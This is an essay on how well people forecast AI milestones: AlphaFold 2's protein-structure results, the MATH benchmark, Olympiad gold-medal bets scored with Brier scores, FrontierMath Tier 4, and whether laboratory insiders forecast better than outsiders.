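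The rest of the field had also improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that fully automatic servers in 2020 did about as well as the best entries of 2018, including AlphaFold. Academic groups had caught up with the first AlphaFold in one round, as AlQuraishi had expected, but by then DeepMind had built AlphaFold 2.

### What other outsiders expected

AlQuraishi seems to have been fairly typical of people in the field. The Oxford student wrote that "nobody was expecting that a solution would be presented too quickly", and that he had chosen protein structure prediction for his doctorate because he thought it needed several more years' work. He wrote this after the result, but his choice of topic makes it more credible than most recollections. He added that he might now need to change topics.

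John Moult had always taken a score above 90 to mean that a program had effectively solved a structure. He told Saplakoglu that when an assessor sent him an impressive model in early summer 2020, he thought it was a one-off until several more arrived. Science News' *Has AlphaFold actually solved biology’s protein-folding problem?* quotes him as saying that until two years earlier the field had been "a long way from anything like a good solution". He does not say in either statement when he had expected a good solution. AlQuraishi's and Saplakoglu's accounts include no dated forecasts from Baker's group or from Metaculus, a website that collects numerical forecasts, although such forecasts may exist elsewhere.

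Outsiders had seen some of the new system's work before CASP14 and had not recognised how good it was. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, CASP's participants pooled their models of ten proteins from the virus whose structures nobody had measured. DeepMind contributed models made with what Jumper and colleagues describe as an earlier version of the CASP14 program. Other groups then applied their methods for judging which models were most accurate, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that only one method ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one protein. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models of them were by far the most accurate.

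Many of the judging methods rely on agreement between models, on the assumption that independent groups are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one. This works when the groups are about equally good. If one group is far ahead, its models differ from all the others and look like errors.

### How AlphaFold 2 worked

AlphaFold 2 replaced nearly every part of the first AlphaFold's method.

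AlphaFold 2 starts with the aligned sequences themselves, in a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each residue. The first AlphaFold used statistics about pairs of residues, which lose information, for example about three residues that change together. AlphaFold 2 also keeps a second table of its current estimates of how each pair of residues is placed relative to each other. If known structures of related proteins are available, it adds up to four as hints.

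The network updates both tables by attention, a technique that language models also use. Convolutional layers pass information mainly between neighbouring entries, whereas with attention the network works out for each entry which others matter, however far away they are in the table. Entry *i* has a list of numbers *q* (its query), and every entry *j* has a list *k* (its key) and a list *v* (its content). The network multiplies the query by each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the contents:

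$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{new}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

If the query matches three keys with strengths 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first entry contributes most. Training adjusts how the network computes the three lists.

AlphaFold 2 applies attention along the rows of the sequence table, which relates residues within one protein, then down the columns, which compares the same residue across proteins. This table also exchanges information with a table of residue pairs. If two columns seem to change together, the network can mark their residues as probably close, and this estimate influences which residues it compares next. *AlphaFold 2*, the slides for a conference talk by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020), describes this as learning which residues are neighbours while already using the answer.

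A second part of the network, the structure module, converts the pair table into positions in space. The first AlphaFold had adjusted the angles of a connected chain, which is awkward because turning an early joint moves everything after it. Jumper compared a protein of 300 residues to a robot arm with 900 joints. AlphaFold 2 instead treats each residue as a small rigid piece that can move freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves them apart in a few steps. It learns from data that consecutive residues must end up next to each other.

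The team trained both parts together. This is called **end-to-end training**, because the program compares the finished structure with the measured one and adjusts the weights all the way back to the treatment of the sequences. In the first AlphaFold, the network had learned to predict good distances and angles, whether or not they led to a good structure. The measure of error in AlphaFold 2 is also unusual. In simplified form, it is

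$$L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left\lVert x_{j}^{(i)} - \hat{x}_{j}^{(i)} \right\rVert$$

where *N* is the number of residues, *x* is the predicted position of residue *j* as seen from residue *i*, and *x̂* is the measured one. If one half of a protein is correct but has swung out of place, residues in that half still see each other correctly, and only the views between the halves count as errors.

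Finally, AlphaFold 2 feeds its result back through the network several times, a step the team called recycling. The student recalled from the conference graphs that the first pass often scored 70 to 80, and that later passes raised the score above 90. This suggests that the first pass usually found the overall shape, and that recycling added much of the detail AlQuraishi had not expected so soon.

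### Many medium-sized gains

When AlQuraishi tried to explain the result in December 2020, he had few details of the method and complained that DeepMind's talk "barely resembled a methods talk". He ranked the use of raw sequences as the most important change, followed by end-to-end training and then a type of attention that gives the same result however the protein is rotated in space. Many machine-learning researchers later gave this last idea most of the credit.

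The developers tested such claims by removing one component at a time and retraining. Jumper described the results in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher than the first AlphaFold. Removing the special attention lowered the score by 2 to 2.5 points, and replacing the raw sequences with pair statistics lowered it by one or two. The largest drop was perhaps 12 to 15 points, at most half the gap between the two systems, in a test where the team seems to have removed both recycling and the special attention. Jumper compared the system to a baseball team that wins with 18 doubles instead of one or two home runs. The losses from separate tests can't simply be added together, because the team had solved many problems in two ways and one solution could cover for the other.

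AlQuraishi had said that further progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs. An outsider watching the literature for one decisive idea could have seen several of AlphaFold 2's ingredients without knowing that together they would add 30 points. AlQuraishi had published an end-to-end program before CASP14, and his group had spent two years on networks that handle rotation in space. His program had done poorly, which may have made the end-to-end approach look less promising than it was.

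More data does not explain the gain. Jumper says the team trained both versions of AlphaFold on the same structures. He also cites later work by AlQuraishi's laboratory, which retrained AlphaFold 2 on a small part of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and found that it still beat the first AlphaFold. He concludes that the new ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data. But he calls the sample 1 per cent of the archive while putting it at about 15,000 of 150,000 structures, which is 10 per cent. If the second figure is right, the ideas were worth at least a tenfold increase.

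Computing power probably helped more. DeepMind trained the final model for a few weeks on about 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which the company said was equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips. Baker's and Zhang's groups each told the conference that they had used roughly four graphics chips for a couple of weeks. The extra computing power may have mattered more in the experiments that led to the final model, since the student estimated that a test that took Baker's group a month could take DeepMind a few hours. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but these were divided among competing groups.

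### What DeepMind's team knew, and when

Most of what the public knows about the team's expectations comes from interviews and lectures that John Jumper gave after 2020. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and David Baker. Hassabis's expectations are harder to establish, because in these accounts it is mostly Jumper who describes Hassabis's part.

| Time | What the team did or believed | When it went on record |
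|---|---|---|
| 2018, some months before the CASP13 result | Hassabis asks whether the team will try to solve the problem or should move to another | 2024 |
| About October 2018 | A first direct structure predictor comes within about 2 points of the first AlphaFold | 2024 |
| After CASP13 | The team works without evolutionary data, then starts again with it | 2024 |
| About late 2019 | A test on roughly 50 published structures falls short | 2024 |
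| Early 2020 | A second test satisfies Jumper; the team is "very sure it worked" | 2024 and 2025 |
| Spring and summer 2020 | The team submits models, each with an estimate of its own accuracy | At the time |
| 1 December 2020 | Jumper presents the method and its failures | The day after the announcement |

According to Saplakoglu, Hassabis asked, "Are we going to go after solving this or not?" If not, he wanted the team to find problems where it could have a bigger effect. Jumper remembers this as the moment when they decided to go ahead. That decision doesn't show that they expected to succeed, and nobody has reported a date or a probability from the discussion. In late 2018, DeepMind may have had no better idea than AlQuraishi of when scores would pass 90.

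According to Jumper's Nobel lecture slides, the team then tried to predict structures without related sequences, partly to work out how to build physics into the network. This also forced the researchers to abandon the highly tuned system that had just won. When they returned to evolutionary data, they trained a network to fill in missing parts of the aligned sequences, and the results were "almost immediately better" than their earlier work.

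The team's foresight came more from being able to test many ideas quickly than from knowing which would work. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that at one stage the network mixed attention with convolutional layers. Someone deleted the convolutional layers without replacing them, and accuracy on new proteins rose. The team had not predicted this, and smaller networks seldom do better in this way. Jumper said that a successful machine-learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten.

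He described the earliest version of AlphaFold 2 as "terrible, but not as terrible as we expected". Accuracy later improved so fast that the team suspected a mistake and looked for one. The researchers then chose about 50 papers from leading journals that had used a new structure to explain what a protein does, and checked whether AlphaFold 2 could have supplied the structure. The predictions were close but missed details that the papers' conclusions depended on. The team spent the next six months making small improvements. Saplakoglu reports that a second test took place a few weeks before CASP14 began, which would probably put the first in the autumn of 2019. The team seems to have become confident between the two tests that it could match experiments.

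On DeepMind's podcast in November 2025, Jumper said "we knew about how we would do in CASP". He gave no figure, and after five years of success he may remember being more certain than he was. He cursed out loud when Moult phoned with the result, but this does not contradict him, since he could not have known how the rivals had done.

The accuracy estimates that the team submitted at the time are better evidence. CASP requires every group to estimate how accurate each part of its model is. AlphaFold 2 calculates these estimates while it predicts the structure, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures whether distances between nearby atoms are right. They are true forecasts, because the team submitted them before the assessors scored the models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues rated the accuracy of the estimates at 0.91 out of 1. According to the conference slides, the typical error for a protein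 was 3.3 points.

The team also used the estimates during the test. Each week a different researcher ran the program, checked the results and looked into any with low confidence. AlphaFold 2 at first did badly on one target, a very long protein with 2,180 residues. It gave its prediction for one domain a confidence of only 37.5, and that prediction scored 16.6. The team then predicted the protein in pieces and used these as templates for the whole, which raised the domain's score to 83.3. It later retrained the network on longer stretches of protein so that the program could handle such chains by itself. The slides list the manual work on another target under "What went badly".

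Jumper and colleagues found that these manual repairs raised the average score by only 1.14 points, to 88.0. Without them, the program would have averaged almost 87 and still won easily. This suggests that the result did not depend on luck during the test, although people have said that the first AlphaFold's did. It also supports Jumper's claim that the team knew roughly how it would do, at least from spring 2020.

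The developers were worse at forecasting what would happen next. Jumper told the podcast that they had expected a celebration, followed by years of work to turn the ideas into useful tools. Instead, biologists used the released program directly. He had thought biologists would need years to learn when to trust it, but they needed months. The team was building a separate program for groups of proteins when two people on Twitter reported that AlphaFold 2 could already handle pairs. They had joined two proteins with a string of arbitrary amino acids and given the result to the program as a single chain, which let them see whether the two stuck together. Jumper said that this was then the best method in the world for that task, and that the developers had not known their program could do it.

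### Whether the problem is solved

CASP's press release called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". Many headlines left out the qualification. Harvard Medicine (2024) suggests that AlphaFold 2 may be the most hyped AI technology in science, and cites a Scientific American headline that one of biology's biggest problems "has finally been solved".

Part of the disagreement is over what "protein folding" means. AlQuraishi distinguished several problems that go by that name: predicting the structure of one domain, of a whole protein, of a complex of several proteins, or of the different shapes one protein can take, and predicting the process by which a protein folds. He credited AlphaFold 2 with solving structure prediction for whole proteins, as long as they were ordinary ones and it had related sequences to use. He called this a "solution" despite those limits because he thought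 the scientific uncertainty had gone. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether the problem would take a year or a century. Afterwards, he thought the unusual cases and the complexes needed only engineering, which could be very hard but which experts would not doubt was possible. He still considered the folding process a scientific problem that might take 5 years or 100.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues discuss two stricter definitions. The first requires a program to work from a single sequence, since a protein's folding doesn't depend on related sequences. AlphaFold 2 came closer to this than earlier programs, because its accuracy on the hardest CASP14 targets did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. In a larger test, however, DeepMind found that accuracy fell when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences.

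The second definition requires an explanation of how the chain folds. The organisers reply that a protein does not need a special route to its final shape, because its falling energy guides it there. They add that many newly designed proteins fold correctly even though their designers planned no route for them. This is a good reason to think that a program can predict the final shape without modelling the process, but it leaves the process itself unexplained. Someone who said in 2018 that nobody would solve protein folding before 2030 could therefore still claim to be right in 2026, although a forecast that no program would reach a median score of 90 before 2030 was wrong by ten years.

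Later programs address some of the problems that AlphaFold 2 left unsolved. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Jumper says that it sometimes produces plausible but wrong structures, whereas AlphaFold 2's mistakes usually looked wrong. Saplakoglu wrote in 2024 that these tools could not simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside a living cell. In June 2026 Jumper still described AlphaFold as a predictor of one kind of experiment and "not a model of the entire cell".

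A large surprise can affect the next forecast. In December 2020, AlQuraishi considered whether AlphaFold 2 could predict the effect of a small change in a protein's sequence, which matters for understanding genetic disease. He wrote that a month earlier he would have said "not very well", but he was no longer sure. His earlier view was correct. Jumper said in 2025 that users quickly learned that AlphaFold was not sensitive to changes in single amino acids.

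Jumper called structure prediction solved with an asterisk, but said the design of new proteins was "not yet solved". Besides having the right shape, an enzyme must work fast enough, last long enough and avoid unwanted reactions, and researchers still have to test it in a laboratory. He doubted that people would still call protein design incredibly difficult in 15 years, which would be 2040.

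## Mathematics from 2021 to 2026: numerical forecasts and the laboratories' own expectations

Few of the people who forecast AI's progress in Go or protein structure prediction gave probabilities, so their errors can be measured only in years. Forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics are better documented. Since 2021, researchers have paid forecasters for full probability distributions, held a tournament and made a public bet, all before anyone knew the outcomes.

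### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group released MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. That August, the best program solved 6.9 per cent of them. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest he set up on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score any program would reach on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Forecasters gave probability distributions, and the $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark went to those whose distributions best fitted the results.

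The forecasters' central forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but a Google language model scored 50.3 per cent. They had not expected a score above 50 until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected such a high score even by then. Google published its result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If it had waited a day, the 2022 forecast would have been much more accurate, but the forecasters would still have been wrong by about three years on when a program would reach 50 per cent.

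The forecasters might have been careless, or the website might have made them look overconfident by limiting how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt could check because he had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, so they had seen only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026. Eli Lifland, who had forecast the 2022 score on his blog, replied to Steinhardt that the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

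Another commenter made the better criticism that the forecasters could have compared MATH with older benchmarks. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, so there was hardly any trend to extend. But on LAMBADA, an older benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the first paper, almost exactly what then happened on MATH. The commenter admitted to having thought of this only afterwards.

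Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he had no dated predictions to test this. He had, however, asked one of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, to forecast the MATH score for July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes a thread in which Wei recalled predicting 30 per cent and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. Programs passed that figure three years early. When Wei wrote the thread, he was leading OpenAI's work on a much harder test.

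The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but slightly overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures. Steinhardt learned quickly from the first year. His own forecast for MATH in June 2023, published in July 2022, was slightly too high, with the result at his 41st percentile according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

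### The odds of a gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems worth up to seven points each, with three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold medals.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, each estimated the chance that a program would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the program had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano settled on 8 per cent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question,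 had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16. Christiano also put 4 per cent on a program solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and said that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him.

Christiano admitted that he had never worked in the field and had almost no trend to extrapolate. Some people who replied were more optimistic. One, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, argued that programs could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry problems if someone first turned the text into algebra. In a year with two geometry problems, that would give 14 points. If programs could also solve the easiest combinatorics problem, which the juror thought more likely than not by 2024, they would need only one or two medium-difficulty problems for gold. Another commenter put the probability at 30 per cent, on intuition alone.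 A play-money prediction market stood at 58 per cent before one trader bet it down to 40.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3 per cent and the experts put it at 8.6 per cent.

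The participants had four months to take account of Google's MATH result. The result was ambiguous, because MATH requires only a final answer, whereas Olympiad contestants have to write proofs. Still, the superforecasters considered an Olympiad gold medal three years later very nearly impossible, even though the best MATH score had just risen sevenfold in less than a year.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

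In July 2024, two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, came within one point of the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that together they had solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. Semafor's *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest* gives the threshold for gold as 29. The programs had more help and more time than the students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. Even so, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the answers, called one construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

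Outsiders adjusted their forecasts after this. The price on the play-money market was soon at 69 per cent, a year before the gold medals and nearly three years after Christiano had estimated the probability at 8 per cent.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted Wei as saying that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked each proof for OpenAI. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model, which the contest's coordinators had marked. Both models worked in ordinary language from the official problems.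 Commenters on the bet at first disagreed about whether OpenAI's result met the terms, but the market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so Christiano's more confident forecast, about the hardest problem, held at that contest.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that public results before the July 2025 gold medals had already shown most of what the models could do. No model did well at first on the US olympiad held in March. By May, Google had reported that Deep Think, the reasoning mode it later used at the IMO, had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 on a common difficulty scale, or "medium-hard". The IMO problems that the models solved two months later were rated between 5 and 25. Someone who followed these results closely could have expected a gold medal, whatever they had expected in 2021, provided the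 contest did not have too many problems like the sixth.

### Scoring the forecasts

A Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For an event that happened, the score is (1 − *p*)², so a forecast of 8 per cent gives 0.92², or about 0.85.

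| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score | Score if no program had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

By this measure everyone did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent. This is weak evidence about their skill, because even a good forecaster sometimes gets a bad score. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 8 per cent to each of 25 events, and two of them happen. The forecaster scores 0.85 on those two and 0.006 on each of the other 23, an average of about 0.07. A person who always says 50 per cent averages 0.25. Christiano's 0.85 would look like bad judgement only if his other 8 per cent forecasts came true far more often than one time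 in twelve.

To compare two forecasters, it is more useful to divide the probability that one gave to the outcome by the probability that the other gave. This is the likelihood ratio. For Yudkowsky and Christiano it is

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit" (a bit is one doubling of the odds). If no program had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit. Reaching odds of 100 to one would take seven independent events like this one, all favouring Yudkowsky. Even the two-to-one ratio may overstate Yudkowsky's advantage. Christiano pointed out that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

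The institute published the probabilities that each group in the tournament had given to the gold medal and to the scores programs reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

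The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models raised the chances of all of them. Multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to one in favour of the experts, but the true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single question.

The institute has scored 38 questions so far, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster technical progress in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned figures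 that change slowly.

### What the researchers themselves expected

In Wei's first week at OpenAI, his colleague Noam Brown asked him when a model would win IMO gold. Wei still thought it "really unlikely in 2025". He told this story in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with the core team's three members. The ideas behind the winning model came together about six months before the interview, and the team decided to attempt the 2025 contest only a couple of months beforehand.

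Brown recalled that even then he had tried to bet another OpenAI researcher that the model would win gold. The other man said there was "really no chance" and would gladly have taken two-to-one odds against it, which Brown understood as a probability below one third. He decided not to bet because it would have been bad for morale. Sheryl Hsu, the team's third member, remembered that the mood was not very optimistic and that the model still had to improve a lot. By the time of the contest, Wei thought they had a strong chance, depending on which problems came up.

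These are recollections, but they are only weeks old, and in them Wei himself is a doubter. When OpenAI announced the result, Brown wrote that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this time the techniques were so new that the result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". Willison reproduced the post the same day.

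Brown's sceptical colleague was less confident than the public market had been ten months earlier, though the market covered any laboratory's program and he was considering only OpenAI's. He worked at OpenAI and had access to its unpublished work two months before its model reached gold, but his forecast was no better than the one outsiders had made from the 2024 result.

At Google DeepMind, Thang Luong led a team of dozens. Shortly before the contest, he persuaded Hassabis and other managers to give the team more computing power for a new training algorithm, which it had about a week to implement. Lam (2025) reported the risk in *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'*: "If it failed, everything could have collapsed." Luong said that the results exceeded expectations and that he had once thought AI would need a long time to solve IMO problems. DeepMind's protein team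 had similarly found a simpler method halfway through its first competition. In both cases the developers changed the system so late that they could not have known its final strength much earlier.

Luong said that Deep Think had finished on 14 July and that Google waited until 21 July to announce the result out of respect for the contest, so insiders knew at most a week before the public did. For AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, the gap was 110 days.

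### FrontierMath Tier 4

Researchers soon needed harder tests. One was FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Tier 4 is its most difficult part. Most of the problems are secret, to keep programs from learning the answers in training. The best scores rose as follows.

| Program | Tier 4 score | Problems in the set |
|---|---|---|
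| Best at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | 50 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | 43, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 43, corrected |

The second and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last score is 42 problems out of 43, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98 per cent. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the one problem that no program had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer measure improvement.

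In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began to survey a standing panel of AI experts. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported that only 23 per cent of them thought programs would master FrontierMath by 2030. The question covered all of FrontierMath, but programs mastered its most difficult tier more than four years before that deadline.

Forecasters with much more recent information also missed. On 9 May 2026, after GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38 per cent, traders on the play-money site Manifold were betting on the year's best Tier 4 score in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. They put 57 per cent on a score between 60 and 80, 12 per cent on one between 80 and 90, and 4 per cent on anything higher. Programs passed 80 about five weeks later. By 16 June, traders in another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*,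 put the chance of a score of at least 80 at 98.9 per cent. The May traders had expected the score to roughly double again in under eight months, so they were hardly pessimistic, but they gave the eventual outcome only a 4 per cent chance.

Part of their miss came from flaws in the test. On 12 June Epoch published a corrected version after an audit found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A program that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that all scores rose after the correction. Anyone extrapolating from the old scores therefore started from figures that were too low, and could not easily have known it.

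OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. The evidence is against this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not, although with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. Astra missed only one problem in its September test, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

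Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants in a survey by the website AI Digest, which included FrontierMath, slightly overestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has tended to underestimate it. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about the longest software task that a program can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that a newly measured model nearly reached 3.4 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

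### Open problems

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Yu Bai, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "My jaw dropped 10 times" (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). An employee's enthusiasm on the day of an announcement is weak evidence of what he had expected. It is more informative that when people gave one of the ten problems to two models already available to the public, both solved it. Outsiders already had access to models that could solve the problem, but did not know this because nobody had tried them on it.

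Announcements of this kind also leave out the failures. Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed their list in advance. They chose 68 unsolved problems, for their interest and difficulty, from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Five programs each had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the others solved none. The best score on Tier 4 was also only about 5 per cent at its launch, but mathematicians already knew the answers to those problems. Nobody knows how difficult the 66 remaining Erdős problems are, so forecasters have even less reason than usual to assume that scores on them will rise as fast.

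## Why forecasts missed, and whether insiders forecast better

The table compares the main forecasts about Go, protein structure and mathematics. It includes a bet by Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. He recalled the bet in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of a September 2021 discussion.

| Forecaster | Position | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Miss | Evidence |
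|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | Outside | 2007 | World-champion Go within 10 years | March 2016 | None, but his method was wrong | Printed beforehand |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | Outside | 2011 | Superhuman Go in 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early | Trend from 2011, as Brundage described it in 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom | Outside | May 2014 | A win over a professional in about 10 years | October 2015 | 8½ years too late | Printed beforehand |
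| Michael Bowling | Outside | Early 2015 | Superhuman Go in at most 5 years | March 2016 | None | Another person's recollection |
| Demis Hassabis | Inside | February 2015 | Go "solved" by about 2016 | March 2016 | None | A listener's report, the next day |
| Lee Sedol | Outside | Early 2016 | He would win 4–1 | He lost 1–4 | Gave defeat a chance of roughly 6% | Press reports beforehand |
| Carl Shulman | Outside | Early 2016 | A bet on AlphaGo, odds unknown | AlphaGo won | None | His recollection in 2021 |
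| Demis Hassabis | Inside | Before the match | 50% for AlphaGo | AlphaGo won | Gave the outcome 50% | His recollection after game one |
| Mohammed AlQuraishi's trend line | Outside | December 2018 | Average of about 85 on hard proteins in 2022 | About 85 in 2020 | 2 years too late | Printed beforehand |
| AlQuraishi's own view | Outside | Before CASP14 | Most scores above 90 in the late 2020s | 2020 | 7 to 9 years too late | His recollection |
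| John Jumper | Inside | Early 2020 | Roughly how AlphaFold 2 would do, no figure | Median of 92.4 | Cannot be scored | His recollection in 2025 |
| Hypermind forecasters | Outside | August 2021 | 50% on MATH in 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late | Recorded |
| Paul Christiano | Outside | November 2021 | 8% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Gave the outcome 8% | Recorded |
| Noam Brown's colleague at OpenAI | Inside | About May 2025 | Under one third for gold that year | Gold in July 2025 | Gave the outcome under one third | Brown's recollection |
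| Manifold traders | Outside | May 2026 | 16% for a FrontierMath Tier 4 score above 80 in 2026 | 88% in June 2026 | Gave the outcome 16% | Recorded |

Four of the fifteen forecasts came from inside a laboratory, and no surviving record from before the event gives any of those four in the forecaster's own words. The outside forecasts are better documented, but they aren't a random sample. People repeat Coulom's forecast because it was so wrong, and Brundage wrote about Yamashita's because it was nearly right.

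### Guesses and trends

Brundage thought people should have expected the Go experts to be surprised. Research on forecasting had already found that explicit models beat intuitive judgement and that quantitative forecasts of technology generally beat qualitative ones. The Go and protein forecasts mostly support his view. The two trend lines were off by one and two years, while Coulom's guess and AlQuraishi's own expectation were off by seven to nine years. AlQuraishi's forecasts are the best test, because he drew the protein trend line himself but doubted it, and it proved more accurate than his own expectation.

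Both sides have exceptions. Bowling's five-year limit was, as far as anyone knows, a guess, but it proved correct. The Manifold traders expected scores to keep doubling, much as a trend would suggest, but still gave the outcome a low probability. Forecasters also have to choose which period to extrapolate from. Coulom's ten-year forecast would follow from the slow progress of 2012 to 2014, while Yamashita's date came from the faster progress of the years before. For MATH, forecasters had hardly any past results to extrapolate from.

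Shulman used the Go trend too, but he also considered how much more DeepMind was spending than earlier developers, how strong AlphaGo had been against Fan Hui, and how DeepMind would decide when to try a match. Anyone could have considered the last of these. A company that chooses the date of its own public test will seldom choose one when it expects to lose, so the challenge to Lee was evidence of AlphaGo's strength before the match began. Shulman gave this account five years later, but in the same conversation he mentioned losing an even-money bet on the American response to Covid-19, so he was not listing only his successes.

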